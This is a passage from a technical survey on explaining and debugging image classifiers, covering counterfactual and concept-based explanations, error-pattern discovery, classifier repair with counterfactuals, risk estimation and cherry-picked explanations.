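Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations*, search among real pictures instead of moving embeddings. Each picture has a list of the objects it contains, and they look for one that gets the desired decision and has a list similar to the original picture's. A hierarchy of concepts determines the distance assigned to each edit. Replacing a cat with a dog has a distance of 2, because the path goes up from cat to mammal and down to dog. Replacing a cat with an ant has a distance of 4, and deleting the cat has a distance of 3. A user can also change the distances to discourage edits that would be impossible in practice.

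For two pictures a and b, they divide the change in the classifier's output F by the total cost D of the edits:

σ(a, b) = |F(a) − F(b)| / D(a, b)

The program then looks for the path with the smallest sum of 1/σ from the original picture to the target class, which favors small conceptual changes that have large effects. In one case, adding a child to a bedroom changed the decision to "playhouse", although the second picture still showed a bedroom.

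In one test, the researchers planted a fault by making the large cubes in one class always grey during training. When they combined the explanations for many pictures, grey and large grey cubes were the most important additions for reaching that class. With a classifier of rooms, the method very often added people, but never computers, to turn a picture into a "computer room". The researchers found that most pictures in this class showed people in rooms that looked like laboratories and had no computers.

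They conclude that people matter more to the classifier than laptops. That may be true, but the lists contained only objects, not properties of the whole scene such as "looks like a laboratory". The presence of people could be a proxy for something else about the room. The method assumes that the lists include every difference that matters, but two real photographs always differ in many ways that the lists leave out.

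### Concepts in a causal model

One can separate a concept's effect from that of others that usually accompany it by changing that concept alone and checking whether the classifier's decision changes. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, combine the classifier with a causal model of the concepts and a generator that turns changed concepts into pictures. They then compute the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that adding a concept would produce a particular decision in pictures that lack the concept and did not originally receive that decision.

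They applied this to a classifier that judges whether faces are attractive and compared the results with TCAV scores. The table covers faces that the classifier had judged unattractive. (The sufficiency figures are for young people only.)

| Change | TCAV, women | Sufficiency, women | TCAV, men | Sufficiency, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.995 | 0.034 | 0.977 | 0.003 |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 0.011 | 0.085 | 0.011 | 0.214 |
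| Remove a big nose | 0.745 | 0.574 | 0.714 | 0.147 |
| Add a five o'clock shadow | 0.256 | 0.139 | 0.251 | 0.117 |

The two definitions could explain part of the disagreement about eyebrows, since a small but consistent effect can raise nearly every face's score without changing many decisions. But they don't explain why removing arched eyebrows changed the decision more often than adding them did. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the TCAV vector picked up other concepts that occur with arched eyebrows, which fits these figures better.

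The generator may also have distorted the results. Adding stubble to women's faces made the classifier judge 13.9% of them attractive, four times as many as adding arched eyebrows did. Either the classifier behaves very strangely or the generator changed more than the stubble. Bjøru and colleagues describe one way this could happen. Their generator learned age as either young or old, so it may make a nearly old person look younger even when instructed to leave age unchanged.

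The causal model adds its own assumptions. For women without make-up, adding make-up changed the decision with probability 0.353 if nothing else changed, and 0.410 if make-up could also affect the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows. The relevant figure depends on the question, and the second is correct only if the causal model is correct. The researchers derived the model's structure from correlations in the data and relied on a language model to decide the direction of many causal links. They concede that the link from gender to smiling could instead come from how the photographs were selected.

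### Features from sparse autoencoders

All these methods need a list of concepts, even if a program writes it, but a sparse autoencoder finds candidate concepts without one. It is a small network that learns to reproduce another network's embeddings through a much wider layer, in which only a few units may be active at a time. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that this layer is usually between two and over 100 times as wide as the embedding. Researchers hope that each unit, or feature, will respond to a single concept, even if the original embedding mixes several concepts in the same numbers. The encoder computes each feature's activation from the embedding, and the decoder uses the activations to reconstruct the embedding, so each feature has separate directions for detecting and inserting it.

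*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contrasts sparse autoencoders with TCAV, which can only test concepts that somebody has already thought of. In one vision model, the researchers found a feature that responds to dental images, a concept few engineers would have included in their concept bank.

Naming the concepts is still difficult. There are more than 100,000 features, too many for anyone to inspect, so researchers commonly show a language model the inputs that activate a feature and ask what they have in common. The answer can be wrong because boats and water still appear together in those inputs. A single feature can also mix different things. In *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026), the examples for one football feature include pictures unrelated to football, and another feature does not distinguish short sleeves from similar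 patterns of colour.

Finding a feature also doesn't show that the classifier uses it. *Concept-SAE* (2025) criticises much work on vision models for only inspecting features. Researchers can also change a feature and observe the output, but they often lack known answers to compare the result with. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes that even a recent dataset of bird images with controlled substitutions was designed for a different kind of model.

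The two approaches can also work together. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) compares concept vectors learned from ordinary embeddings with ones learned from sparse autoencoder features, in systems that grade the speech of language learners. The researchers translate the second kind back into the embedding space so that they can apply the same slope test to both. Using the autoencoder may reduce the mixing of concepts within the embedding, but it can't correct a biased choice of examples, because both kinds of vector are learned from the same recordings.

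### Steps that match no picture

CCE, CounTEX and DeX all change an embedding and run the classifier on the result, but there may be no image with the new embedding. In Freiesleben's terms, an embedding without an image can't be an adversarial example because it has no true label. The change can still act like an adversarial attack if it alters the classifier's decision for reasons unrelated to the named concept.

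A bank of 170 meaningless vectors with sensible names could correct many errors. In an embedding of 512 numbers, a step in a random direction typically changes a score at only about 4% of the steepest possible rate, but a search that can freely combine 170 random directions can reach about √(170/512), or 58%, of that rate. With three vectors picked at random, the figure is only about 8%, though a search that picks the best three would do better. Short explanations are therefore harder to produce by accident, as well as easier to read.

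The DeX researchers tested random steps by adding 200 different random vectors to the embedding of each private photograph. At least one vector changed the decision with a confidence of 0.5 or more for 22% of the photographs in one dataset and 46% in the other. At a confidence of 0.7 or more, the shares fell to 3% and 26%. DeX therefore ignores changes with low confidence, which removes most accidental changes in the first dataset but not in the second. This filter would also be less useful against a search that follows the gradient, since an attack can reach very high confidence, as with the noise classified as a zebra.

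CCE limits how much of each concept it adds or removes. These limits exclude some impossible embeddings, but an embedding can satisfy all of them without matching any picture. Abid and colleagues provide better evidence in their test with planted correlations. CCE named the planted concept far more often for models trained with the correlation than for models trained without it, which wouldn't happen if its steps were arbitrary. RCAV, a method that Doumanoglou and colleagues use, has a similar safeguard. It moves the embedding along a concept vector and counts the effect only if it differs significantly from the effects of random directions.

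The most direct way to check a concept score is to edit the image. The CounTEX paper describes a hippopotamus that a classifier mistook for a rhinoceros. According to CounTEX's explanation, adding "water" and removing "field" would correct the error. The researchers used an image editor to replace the background with water while keeping the animal, and the classifier then labelled it "hippopotamus". The training data also support the explanation, since most rhinoceroses stood in fields and many hippopotamuses were in water.

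This is one picture, and the editor could have introduced other changes, as generative models sometimes do. The classifier worked directly in CLIP's space, so the example doesn't test the translation between spaces. It also doesn't show whether the water or the missing field made the difference, because the edit changed both. Putting the same hippopotamus in front of a plain wall would help separate the two effects.

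## From single errors to error patterns

Suppose an engineer replaces the background in one misclassified picture of a hippopotamus with water, and the classifier then gets it right. She still doesn't know whether the classifier regularly fails on hippopotamuses in fields or whether this picture was an isolated case. Collecting more training pictures of hippopotamuses in fields would help if the failure is regular, but would be a waste if it isn't.

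An error pattern is a group of inputs that meets three conditions:

- The inputs share a property that people can name, such as snow, so that anyone can recognise further members of the group.
- The classifier's error rate is higher on these inputs than on comparable inputs without the property.
- The difference appears again in new data that played no part in finding it.

### Comparing errors with correct decisions

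Suppose the engineer looks through 100 misclassified photographs and finds snow in 60 of them. She can't infer anything about the error rate until she has also looked at photographs that the classifier got right. If the classifier gets 10% of its inputs wrong, 1,000 photographs contain 100 errors and 900 correct decisions. If 20% of the correct ones show snow, there are 240 photographs with snow in total (60 errors and 180 correct decisions), and the error rate among them is 60/240, or 25%. The table compares this with a case in which snow is almost as common among the correct decisions as among the errors:

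| Snow in 100 errors | Snow in 100 correct decisions | Error rate with snow | Error rate without snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 55 | 10.8% | 9.0% |
| 60 | 20 | 25.0% | 5.3% |

The difference between 60% and 55% could easily be due to chance, because its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100) ≈ 0.07, or seven percentage points. The difference between 60% and 20% is more than six times its standard error, so it is a lead worth testing.

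If snow is more common among a classifier's errors than among its correct decisions, it may be causing the errors or may only be correlated with their cause. For example, if most photographs of wolves show snow, and the classifier mistakes wolves for huskies whether or not there is snow, snow will be more common among the errors even though it doesn't cause them. Comparing errors with correct decisions separately for each class would reveal this.

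The engineer has probably checked other properties too. If she tested all 168 concepts that Abid and colleagues kept in their bank, about eight would appear significant at the usual 5% level even if none had any effect. She can guard against this by choosing the property on one set of pictures and measuring the error rate on another. A hundred new photographs with snow would be enough to tell an error rate of 25% from one of 10%, since the standard error is then about four points. With only 15 photographs, the standard error would be about eleven points.

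She also has to decide how large a difference is worth her time. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measure it as a gap:

gap = accuracy on the whole class − accuracy on the group

In the main analysis, a description of a group counts as correct only if the gap is more than 20 percentage points. The snow in the example wouldn't qualify, because accuracy falls only 15 points, from 90% overall to 75% with snow. Many engineers would still want to know about it.

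### Adding up explanations of single errors

CCE has a batch mode that explains many errors together. Instead of finding separate concept weights for each picture, it looks for one set of weights that corrects N errors as well as possible on average. It minimises

(1/N) Σⱼ −log p(yⱼ | bⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢdᵢᵐᵃˣcᵢ) + α Σᵢ|wᵢ| + β|w|

where bⱼ is the embedding of picture j and yⱼ is its true label. The penalties are the same as for a single picture. The limits on each weight are the averages of the limits for the individual pictures. Abid and colleagues tested the batch mode on their 20 planted correlations, at several strengths, and report that it ranked the planted concept among the main causes.

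The averaged limits can allow changes that CCE would forbid for a single picture. Suppose six of ten misclassified zebras have no visible stripes, so CCE may add up to 1.5 of "stripes" to each, while the other four clearly have stripes and a limit of 0. The shared limit is then 0.9, and the batch mode can add stripes to zebras that already have them. With shared weights, the effects on opposite errors can also cancel out. If a batch contains equal numbers of missed collapsed lungs and false alarms, removing "lateral view" may correct one kind of error while making the other worse, and the concept may get a score near zero. An engineer should therefore sort the errors by true and predicted class before running the batch mode.

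One can also explain each error separately and combine the results. Abid and colleagues did this and found "dark skin type" in 23 of 24 explanations and "lateral view" in 150 of 150. Goldwasser and Hooker averaged changed descriptors over many counterfactuals, and the edits that revealed the planted grey cubes were also combined from many counterfactuals.

Neither the batch mode nor Abid and colleagues' counts include correct decisions, so neither can show a raised error rate. In the planted-correlation test, CCE pointed to the missing building for every misclassified elephant, but the classifier was right on 41 of 50 images with buildings and 36 of 50 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

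The X-ray example has a similar gap. Abid and colleagues report that the model's AUC was 0.903 on data from the hospital where it was trained and 0.779 on data from the other hospital. (The AUC is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it.) But the hospitals may differ in equipment and patients as well as in their use of side views. Comparing the model's performance on frontal and side views from the other hospital would better test whether the view is responsible for the drop.

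### Clusters of errors

A concept bank limits the search to properties that somebody thought of beforehand. Clustering methods, also called slice discovery algorithms, group the errors first and describe them afterward. Two such methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, compute an embedding for each image and look for groups of similar images on which the classifier does badly, though they use different embeddings and clustering algorithms. An engineer then looks at the images in each cluster and tries to say what they have in common. Another model can write the description instead, but Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that such descriptions are often nonsensical.

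Researchers have often judged these methods by whether the images in a cluster seem to belong together. The paper that introduced Spotlight, an earlier method, argued that it was better than a competitor whose clusters seemed to have little in common. But images can share an obvious property that has nothing to do with the errors. Suppose a network misses 20% of 1,000 giraffes, and 200 of the giraffes stand in front of trees. If trees make no difference, the network misses about 40 of those 200. A program that looks for clusters with many errors might return 20 of these 40. An engineer who saw 20 missed giraffes, all in front of trees, might blame the trees, even though the error rate is 20% with or without them.

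Johnson and colleagues tested how often people draw correct conclusions from clusters. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and ran both methods on its results for airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For comparison, they made groups of randomly chosen errors. There were 60 groups, 20 from each source, and each showed its top 20 images. Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each looked at 12 groups without knowing their source. For each group, the students described where they thought the network did badly.

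To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to find photographs that might match it and selected up to 40 by hand that really did. They then compared the network's accuracy on these with its accuracy on 100 typical photographs of the same object. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had at least 15 matching photographs and so could be checked:

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Average number of the 20 images that matched the description |
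|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's clusters were as easy to describe as Domino's, but far fewer of the descriptions were correct. Within the two methods' clusters, the number of images that matched a description had almost no relation to whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% overall. The three people who saw each cluster all gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the clusters, and gave three different descriptions for 30%.

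The percentages are uncertain for several reasons. An accuracy measured on 15 photographs can easily be off by ten points or more, so some descriptions will have landed on the wrong side of the 20-point threshold. The 100 photographs closest to "a photo of a giraffe" are probably clearer than most giraffe photographs, which would make every description look more accurate. The matching photographs also seem to come from the test set that the clustering methods had searched, which would favour Domino and PlaneSpot if they included images from the cluster itself. These uncertainties don't make a neat cluster better evidence of a fault. By the study's standard, an engineer who acted on every PlaneSpot cluster would have been wrong about half the time.

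### What practitioners find and miss

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, watched 18 machine learning practitioners look for faults in a classifier for ten bird species. Six had little or no experience with image models, and seven had more than four years. In sessions of about an hour, the participants used an interface that combined saliency maps with lists of named features. The interface showed how often each feature occurred in the images assigned to a class, and how often those assignments were correct.

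The researchers had deliberately introduced several faults. A cactus appeared in every training picture of a Gila woodpecker and in no picture of another species. The only pine grosbeaks in the training pictures were red males, so the classifier failed on yellow females. It also recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them, which caused no visible errors because the mergansers in the test pictures were on water too.

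Two thirds of the practitioners identified faults successfully. On average, they found 3.5 faults along with suitable corrections, and the most successful found seven. Five suggested adding classes, for example by separating male and female pine grosbeaks. The results are encouraging, but the study had no comparison group working without explanations, so it can't show how much the interface helped. The researchers also discussed four particular failures with every participant and gave hints about faults that caused no visible errors. They left three very experienced participants out of their graphs. Each had found fewer than two faults, partly because they didn't want to look for faults in the features the classifier used.

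Participants mostly started with the species that the classifier often got wrong, and forgot that it could rely on the wrong feature for a species it classified accurately. Any search that starts from errors has this weakness. If every merganser in the test set is on water, relying on the water produces no error pattern, and the fault will only appear when someone photographs a merganser on land. Some participants noticed such faults by accident while investigating something else. Others saw words such as "water" or "branch" in the list of features and realised that these shouldn't identify a bird.

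Several participants formed a theory from very few images and didn't check it further. One decided that the classifier relied on colour for most species, looked for confirmation in pictures of other birds, and then stopped searching. Single errors were hard to explain, even for experts. When the classifier mistook a lesser goldfinch for a hairy woodpecker, only two participants, both very experienced, suggested a plausible cause. The others said they needed more examples of the same error to compare.

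### Test images that vary one property

An engineer who suspects that snow causes errors can test this without waiting for more snowy photographs, by adding snow to existing ones and seeing whether the classifier makes more mistakes. Abid and colleagues did something similar when they gradually turned 25 pictures of Granny Smith apples grey. A simple program can add blur or change the brightness by fixed amounts, but realistic snow or a new background usually requires a generative model.

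Each original photograph then serves as the comparison for its edited version. Suppose she adds snow to 200 photographs, and the classifier's decision goes from right to wrong on 30 and from wrong to right on 4. The error rate has risen by 26 out of 200, or 13 percentage points. If snow had no effect, the 34 changes should split about evenly between the two directions, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 tries.

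The generative model itself may have caused some of the new errors. To check this, the engineer can have it redraw the same 200 photographs without adding snow. If this alone produces 20 additional errors, most of the apparent effect comes from the redrawing. Somebody also has to check the true labels, because a photograph no longer has a clear label if snow completely hides the dog.

While designing their interface, Balayn and colleagues interviewed practitioners, a few of whom wanted to run tests of this kind, such as removing the cactus from a picture. The researchers considered this too complex to build and offered an approximation based on the named features. Generative models have since made such edits easier, but the results still need checking.

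### Repairing the classifier with counterfactuals

If the cactus explains the errors on Gila woodpeckers, training that breaks the link between the cactus and the species should reduce those errors, especially for woodpeckers with no cactus nearby. A repair therefore also tests the diagnosis. The test can mislead, because additional training can improve a classifier for unrelated reasons and a poor repair can fail even if the diagnosis is right.

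Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), whose 2023 version introduced the terms "true" and "false" counterfactual, uses counterfactuals to make the repair. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, develop it further. One of their examples is a classifier for blond hair that saw few blond men during training and so relies partly on gender. CFKD works as follows:

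1. For each training image, choose a different class and generate a counterfactual with SCE, the smoothed search described earlier. From a picture of a blond woman, this might produce a blond man whom the classifier labels "not blond".
2. Show both pictures to the teacher, who decides whether the feature that determines the class has changed. The hair is still blond, so this is a false counterfactual.
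3. Add the false counterfactual to the training data with the original label, "blond".
4. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged data.
5. Generate counterfactuals for a separate set of validation images and compute the feedback accuracy, which is the share that the teacher accepts as true.
6. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds and keep the version of the classifier with the highest feedback accuracy.

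(The paper's main text also adds true counterfactuals to the training data, with the new class as their label, while its pseudo-code adds only false ones.)

CFKD needs feedback accuracy because ordinary accuracy can hide the fault. The researchers' industrial dataset contains 1,507 images of ovarian follicles. Growing follicles are usually larger than primordial ones, but experts tell them apart by their granulosa cells. A classifier that used only size would be right on 776 small primordial follicles and 459 large growing ones, for an accuracy of 82%, and wrong on the other 272. If the validation images have the same imbalance, ordinary accuracy would favour this shortcut. Feedback accuracy should be low, because the counterfactuals would change the follicle's size and the teacher would reject them. But it can detect a fault only if the generative model can produce the change that reveals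 it, so it would be unreliable if the model never changed a follicle's size.

Bender and colleagues compared CFKD with six alternatives, counting the unrepaired classifier, on five datasets. They divided each dataset into four groups, by class and by whether the misleading feature was present, and averaged the accuracies of the groups. A classifier that relies entirely on the misleading feature gets two groups right and two wrong, which gives a score of 50%. The table shows the results in per cent:

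| Dataset | Misleading feature | Original classifier | Best other method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Background brightness | 51.1 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling faces | Copyright tag | 51.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17 (cancer cells) | Hospital | 55.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | Size | 65.9 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD improved the classifier on all five datasets and came first on every one except Camelyon17, where another method, RR-ClArC, did better. Its lead for blond hair was only 1.6 points, although Bender and colleagues say it won by a wide margin on all four. Adding generated variations of the training images without a teacher made no difference on three datasets and helped much less than CFKD on the other two, so CFKD's improvement isn't just the result of having more images.

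### How much depends on the teacher

In most of these experiments, the teacher was an "oracle", a second network trained on additional data from which the researchers had removed the artificial correlation. If the oracle and the classifier assign a counterfactual to different classes, the researchers take the oracle's class as correct and add the picture to the training data. Bender and colleagues say that CFKD was at a disadvantage because they gave the other methods perfect labels for the four groups. But practitioners rarely have an oracle either, and those who do could use it instead of the faulty classifier.

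The researchers compared different teachers on the Square dataset, using a weaker correlation and one round of CFKD. The classifier improved most with the oracle, but it also improved with a person and with a program that checked whether the change fell in the relevant part of the image. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, so CFKD depends on correct answers, and a confused teacher can make the classifier much worse. The comparison is weak evidence of how well people would do on medical images, because anyone can see whether a square has become brighter, whereas judging granulosa cells takes training.

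The success of a repair also depends on how the counterfactuals are generated. With ACE instead of SCE, the score for smiling faces was almost the same (79.4%), but the classifiers for Square and Camelyon17 didn't improve. With DiME, the result on Camelyon17 was worse than before the repair. Since the researchers had planted these correlations themselves, the failures show that an unsuccessful repair doesn't disprove a diagnosis.

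An improvement doesn't prove a particular diagnosis either. CFKD also helped classifiers trained without the planted correlation, which Bender and colleagues take as a sign that it corrects other, unknown faults. Comparing the counterfactuals from before and after the repair is a more specific check. In the examples shown, they changed the copyright tag or the follicle size before the repair, and the facial expression or the granulosa cells after it. We would expect this if the repair had removed the intended fault, but these are only a few selected images.

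### Removing a concept and retraining

A concept bottleneck model scores each concept in a list and then predicts the class from those scores alone, usually with a simple linear layer. An expert can therefore read the list and delete concepts that should not affect the prediction. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) shows that deleting them is often not enough. The remaining concepts may contain some of the same information, or the model may have relied so heavily on the deleted ones that it has little left to predict from.

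Their method, CBDebug, uses the expert's choices to change the training data. Suppose the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the expert marks background concepts such as "beach" and "forest" for removal. CBDebug then does the following:

1. Record how strongly each training image activates the marked concepts.
2. Make a copy of these records and shuffle the class labels, so that the backgrounds no longer predict the class.
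3. Train a small classifier to tell the shuffled records from the original ones. If it gives a record a probability η of being shuffled, the image gets the weight η/(1 − η).
4. Mix pictures of the marked concepts into images with low weights, without changing the labels. For example, a waterbird on water might get some bamboo.
5. Retrain the model on the altered images, using the weights.

Suppose that 45 of 50 waterbirds are on water and 45 of 50 landbirds are on land. After shuffling, each of the four combinations should occur about 25 times. A waterbird on water then gets a weight of 25/45, or about 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 25/5, or 5. Together, the five waterbirds on land now count as much in training as the 45 on water.

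Enouen and Galhotra asked six people to mark concepts in two kinds of model. PIP-Net uses 100 to 200 typical image patches as its concepts, and Post-hoc CBM uses 10 to 30 concepts with names. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, on the group where each model did worst, such as waterbirds on land. (MetaShift is a dataset for testing models on objects in unfamiliar contexts.)

| Model and dataset | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, then ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
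|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |

CBDebug did better than removal or ordinary retraining in all four cases. Its largest gain, for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, is also the least certain, because the results had a standard deviation of 16 points between sessions. The weights without the mixed-in pictures scored 55.6% there, slightly better than the full method.

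The concepts in the retrained models help explain the differences. After users removed backgrounds such as "beach" and "forest", ordinary retraining made the model rely on "water" and "bamboo" instead. After CBDebug, the five most important concepts for each class all described birds. These results support the diagnosis that the model relied on the background as a whole, and show why deleting one named concept may not fix the fault.

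A language model can do the marking instead of a person. Using the language model's choices, CBDebug raised the worst-group accuracy of Post-hoc CBM from 25.8% to 58.3% on Waterbirds and from 84.5% to 87.5% on MetaShift. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7% because the model became less accurate on other groups. Simply deleting the concepts that the language model chose reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 2.5%. CBDebug also assumes that a misleading concept is misleading for every class. If water is a poor sign of one species but a reasonable sign of another, the expert can't express this by keeping or deleting "water".

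### Training without a diagnosis

Counterfactual training, the method that Altmeyer and colleagues use, applies counterfactuals from the start, before anyone has found a fault. During training, a program repeatedly picks some of the inputs, chooses a target class for each at random, and searches for counterfactuals with the current version of the classifier. The training objective is a sum of four terms:

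ordinary error + λ₁ · divergence + λ₂ · adversarial error + λ₃ · size penalty

The divergence penalises finished counterfactuals that differ from real members of the target class. The adversarial error penalises wrong decisions on the slightly altered inputs saved during the search. The size penalty keeps the quantities used to compute the divergence from growing too large. Developers can also protect features that people can't change, such as age, so that the classifier learns to depend on them less.

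Altmeyer and colleagues report that their measure of counterfactual implausibility fell by up to 90%. When some features were protected, the changes needed to reach a different decision became 19% smaller on average. The classifiers also became more robust to adversarial examples. A refused loan applicant could then be more likely to get realistic advice that doesn't depend on her age.

These results don't show that the classifiers had stopped relying on spurious correlations. Counterfactual training has no teacher to judge whether the true label has changed, and it bases plausibility on the training data. If every Gila woodpecker in the data sits on a cactus, a plausible counterfactual for that species would include a cactus, and the training might even strengthen the classifier's association between the two.

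## What the findings say about model risk

An engineer who has found an error pattern, or believes she has repaired one, still has to decide whether the classifier is safe enough to use. That depends on its risk, meaning how often it fails in use, weighted by the harm of each failure. If she sorts the inputs into groups that don't overlap, the risk per input is

risk = Σ (share of inputs in the group × error rate in the group × harm of an error)

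Suppose the postal service's classifier misreads 40% of the addresses that rain has blurred and 5% of all others. As in the story that Freiesleben tells, each error costs the service €5. The total then depends on the weather:

| Share of blurred addresses | Errors on blurred addresses, per 10,000 parcels | Other errors | Total error rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80 | 490 | 5.7% | €2,850 |
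| 30% | 1,200 | 350 | 15.5% | €7,750 |

The classifier is the same in both rows, so a counterfactual or concept method would explain a given error in the same way. But a repair that lowered the error rate on blurred addresses to 5% would save €350 in the first case and €5,250 in the second. The share of blurred addresses has to be measured on the parcels that arrive, because the share in a test set may be much higher or lower. Counting blurred addresses does not require the true labels.

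The harm matters as much as the frequency. If the blurred parcels contain medicines and each lost one costs €100, the 80 errors in the first row cost €8,000, while the other 490, at €5 each, cost only €2,450. The €5 is only what the service pays the sender. A patient waiting for the parcel may lose much more, so somebody has to decide whose losses to count.

### From one failure to a failure rate

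An adversarial example shows that the classifier fails on at least one input. If nobody tampers with the parcels, a zero with exactly those stray dots may never arrive, so the example adds almost nothing to the risk. But an attacker can make a rare input common. If he posts 1,000 parcels with dotted zeros and the classifier misreads 90% of them, he collects €4,500. To estimate this risk, the engineer needs to know how much such inputs cost to produce and how soon the service would notice them.

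The distance to the decision boundary doesn't give the failure rate either. In the earlier photograph example, an invisible change flipped the decision, but random noise of the same size would almost never do so. Blur changes a picture much more but happens whenever it rains, so a classifier can tolerate every small change to a clear address and still misread most blurred ones.

An adversarial example may exist even if a search finds none, as the failed attacks on defensive distillation showed. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva point out in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019) that most attacks with full access to a model follow gradients and aren't guaranteed to succeed. Even a perfect search around one photograph would not show whether there is an adversarial example near another.

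A concept score suggests a cause, which the hospital still has to test, for example by taking frontal X-rays of the patients whose side views the classifier got wrong. To estimate the risk, the hospital would also need to know how many side views it takes and how often the classifier gets them wrong, and CCE's scores don't include either number.

The concept bank also limits which failures an engineer can name. In the first row of the table, blur accounts for 80 of the 570 errors, or 14%. If "blur" is the only relevant concept in her bank, a report on named patterns would omit the other 86%. A random sample of parcels would include errors of this kind even if nobody could explain them.

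### Counting errors in fresh cases

Suppose the engineer tests the classifier on 300 fresh cases, which played no part in training, diagnosis or repair, and it makes no errors. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting it to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a classifier makes no errors on 300 test cases, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. If the rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would finish without an error. For larger error-free samples, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so getting it below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without an error. A single error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

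An error rate of 1% may still be too high. At a million parcels a year, it would mean 10,000 errors and €50,000 in payments. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 300 parcels came from 30 senders, each with ten nearly identical labels, the effective sample size would be closer to 30, and the limit would be about 10%.

A low overall error rate can also hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose the classifier reads every clear address correctly but misreads 40% of the blurred ones, which make up 2% of parcels. The overall error rate is only 0.8%, and about 9% of 300-parcel samples would contain no errors. A typical sample would include only six blurred addresses, too few to estimate their error rate reliably. The engineer would have to test 300 blurred addresses separately, which means searching about 15,000 parcels to find them. Concept methods help by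 suggesting which groups to test this way.

### Several true explanations for one refusal

A counterfactual explanation can be true and still mislead people about the classifier. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a lender, Bob, who refuses Alice a loan. He tells her that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. He doesn't mention that she would also have got it if she were a man, even though that explanation needs only one change and he has said that he prefers explanations with fewer changes. Alice gets a raise, applies again two years later and receives the loan. The explanation was useful as advice, but it left out the effect of her sex, which she would have needed to know about to contest the refusal.

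Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking relative to a fixed procedure that specifies the classifiers, the search methods and a rule for ranking the results, including ties. Bob cherry-picks if he reports anything except the top-ranked result.

A lender can choose the rule for ranking counterfactuals after seeing the results. Suppose a woman of 30 earns €25,000 in a temporary job. One counterfactual changes her income to €28,000 and her gender. Another changes her income to €26,000, her job to a permanent one and her age to 31. Counting changed features favours the first, which has two changes against three. But if the lender rescales the features and uses Euclidean distance, the distances are 1.044 and 1.025 respectively, so the second ranks first and the explanation no longer mentions gender. Both rules are reasonable, and the law doesn't clearly settle the choice. The Court of Justice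 accepted that a lender could explain how far a variation in the data would have changed the result, but it left open which variation to report.

Even with the code, an auditor may struggle to catch a provider that misstates how it chooses explanations. The researchers ran a program called DiCE on the Adult records with ten random seeds, which gave up to ten candidate explanations per person. They imagined a provider that claims to report the explanation with the fewest changes but secretly avoids those involving sex, relationship or marital status. The reported explanations were consistent with the claim for all of the first ten people, but inconsistent for eight of the first 100. At that rate, an auditor would need to check about 36 randomly chosen cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one inconsistency.

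Cherry-picking is even harder to detect without fixed seeds. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs. In each pair, one run could change every feature and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so a restriction needn't make the explanations look worse. DiCE stops at the first counterfactual it finds, and a search that reliably found the best one would make such results less likely. But different methods also gave different results, and a provider can try several and mention only one. The researchers therefore recommend reproducible, standardised procedures instead of relying on auditors to detect cherry-picking afterwards.

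Another reply is to report several different counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues suggested. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows how much ten algorithms can disagree about one case. It also notes that this variety can help people debug their own company's model. The variety helps Alice only if someone other than Bob chooses which counterfactuals to report.

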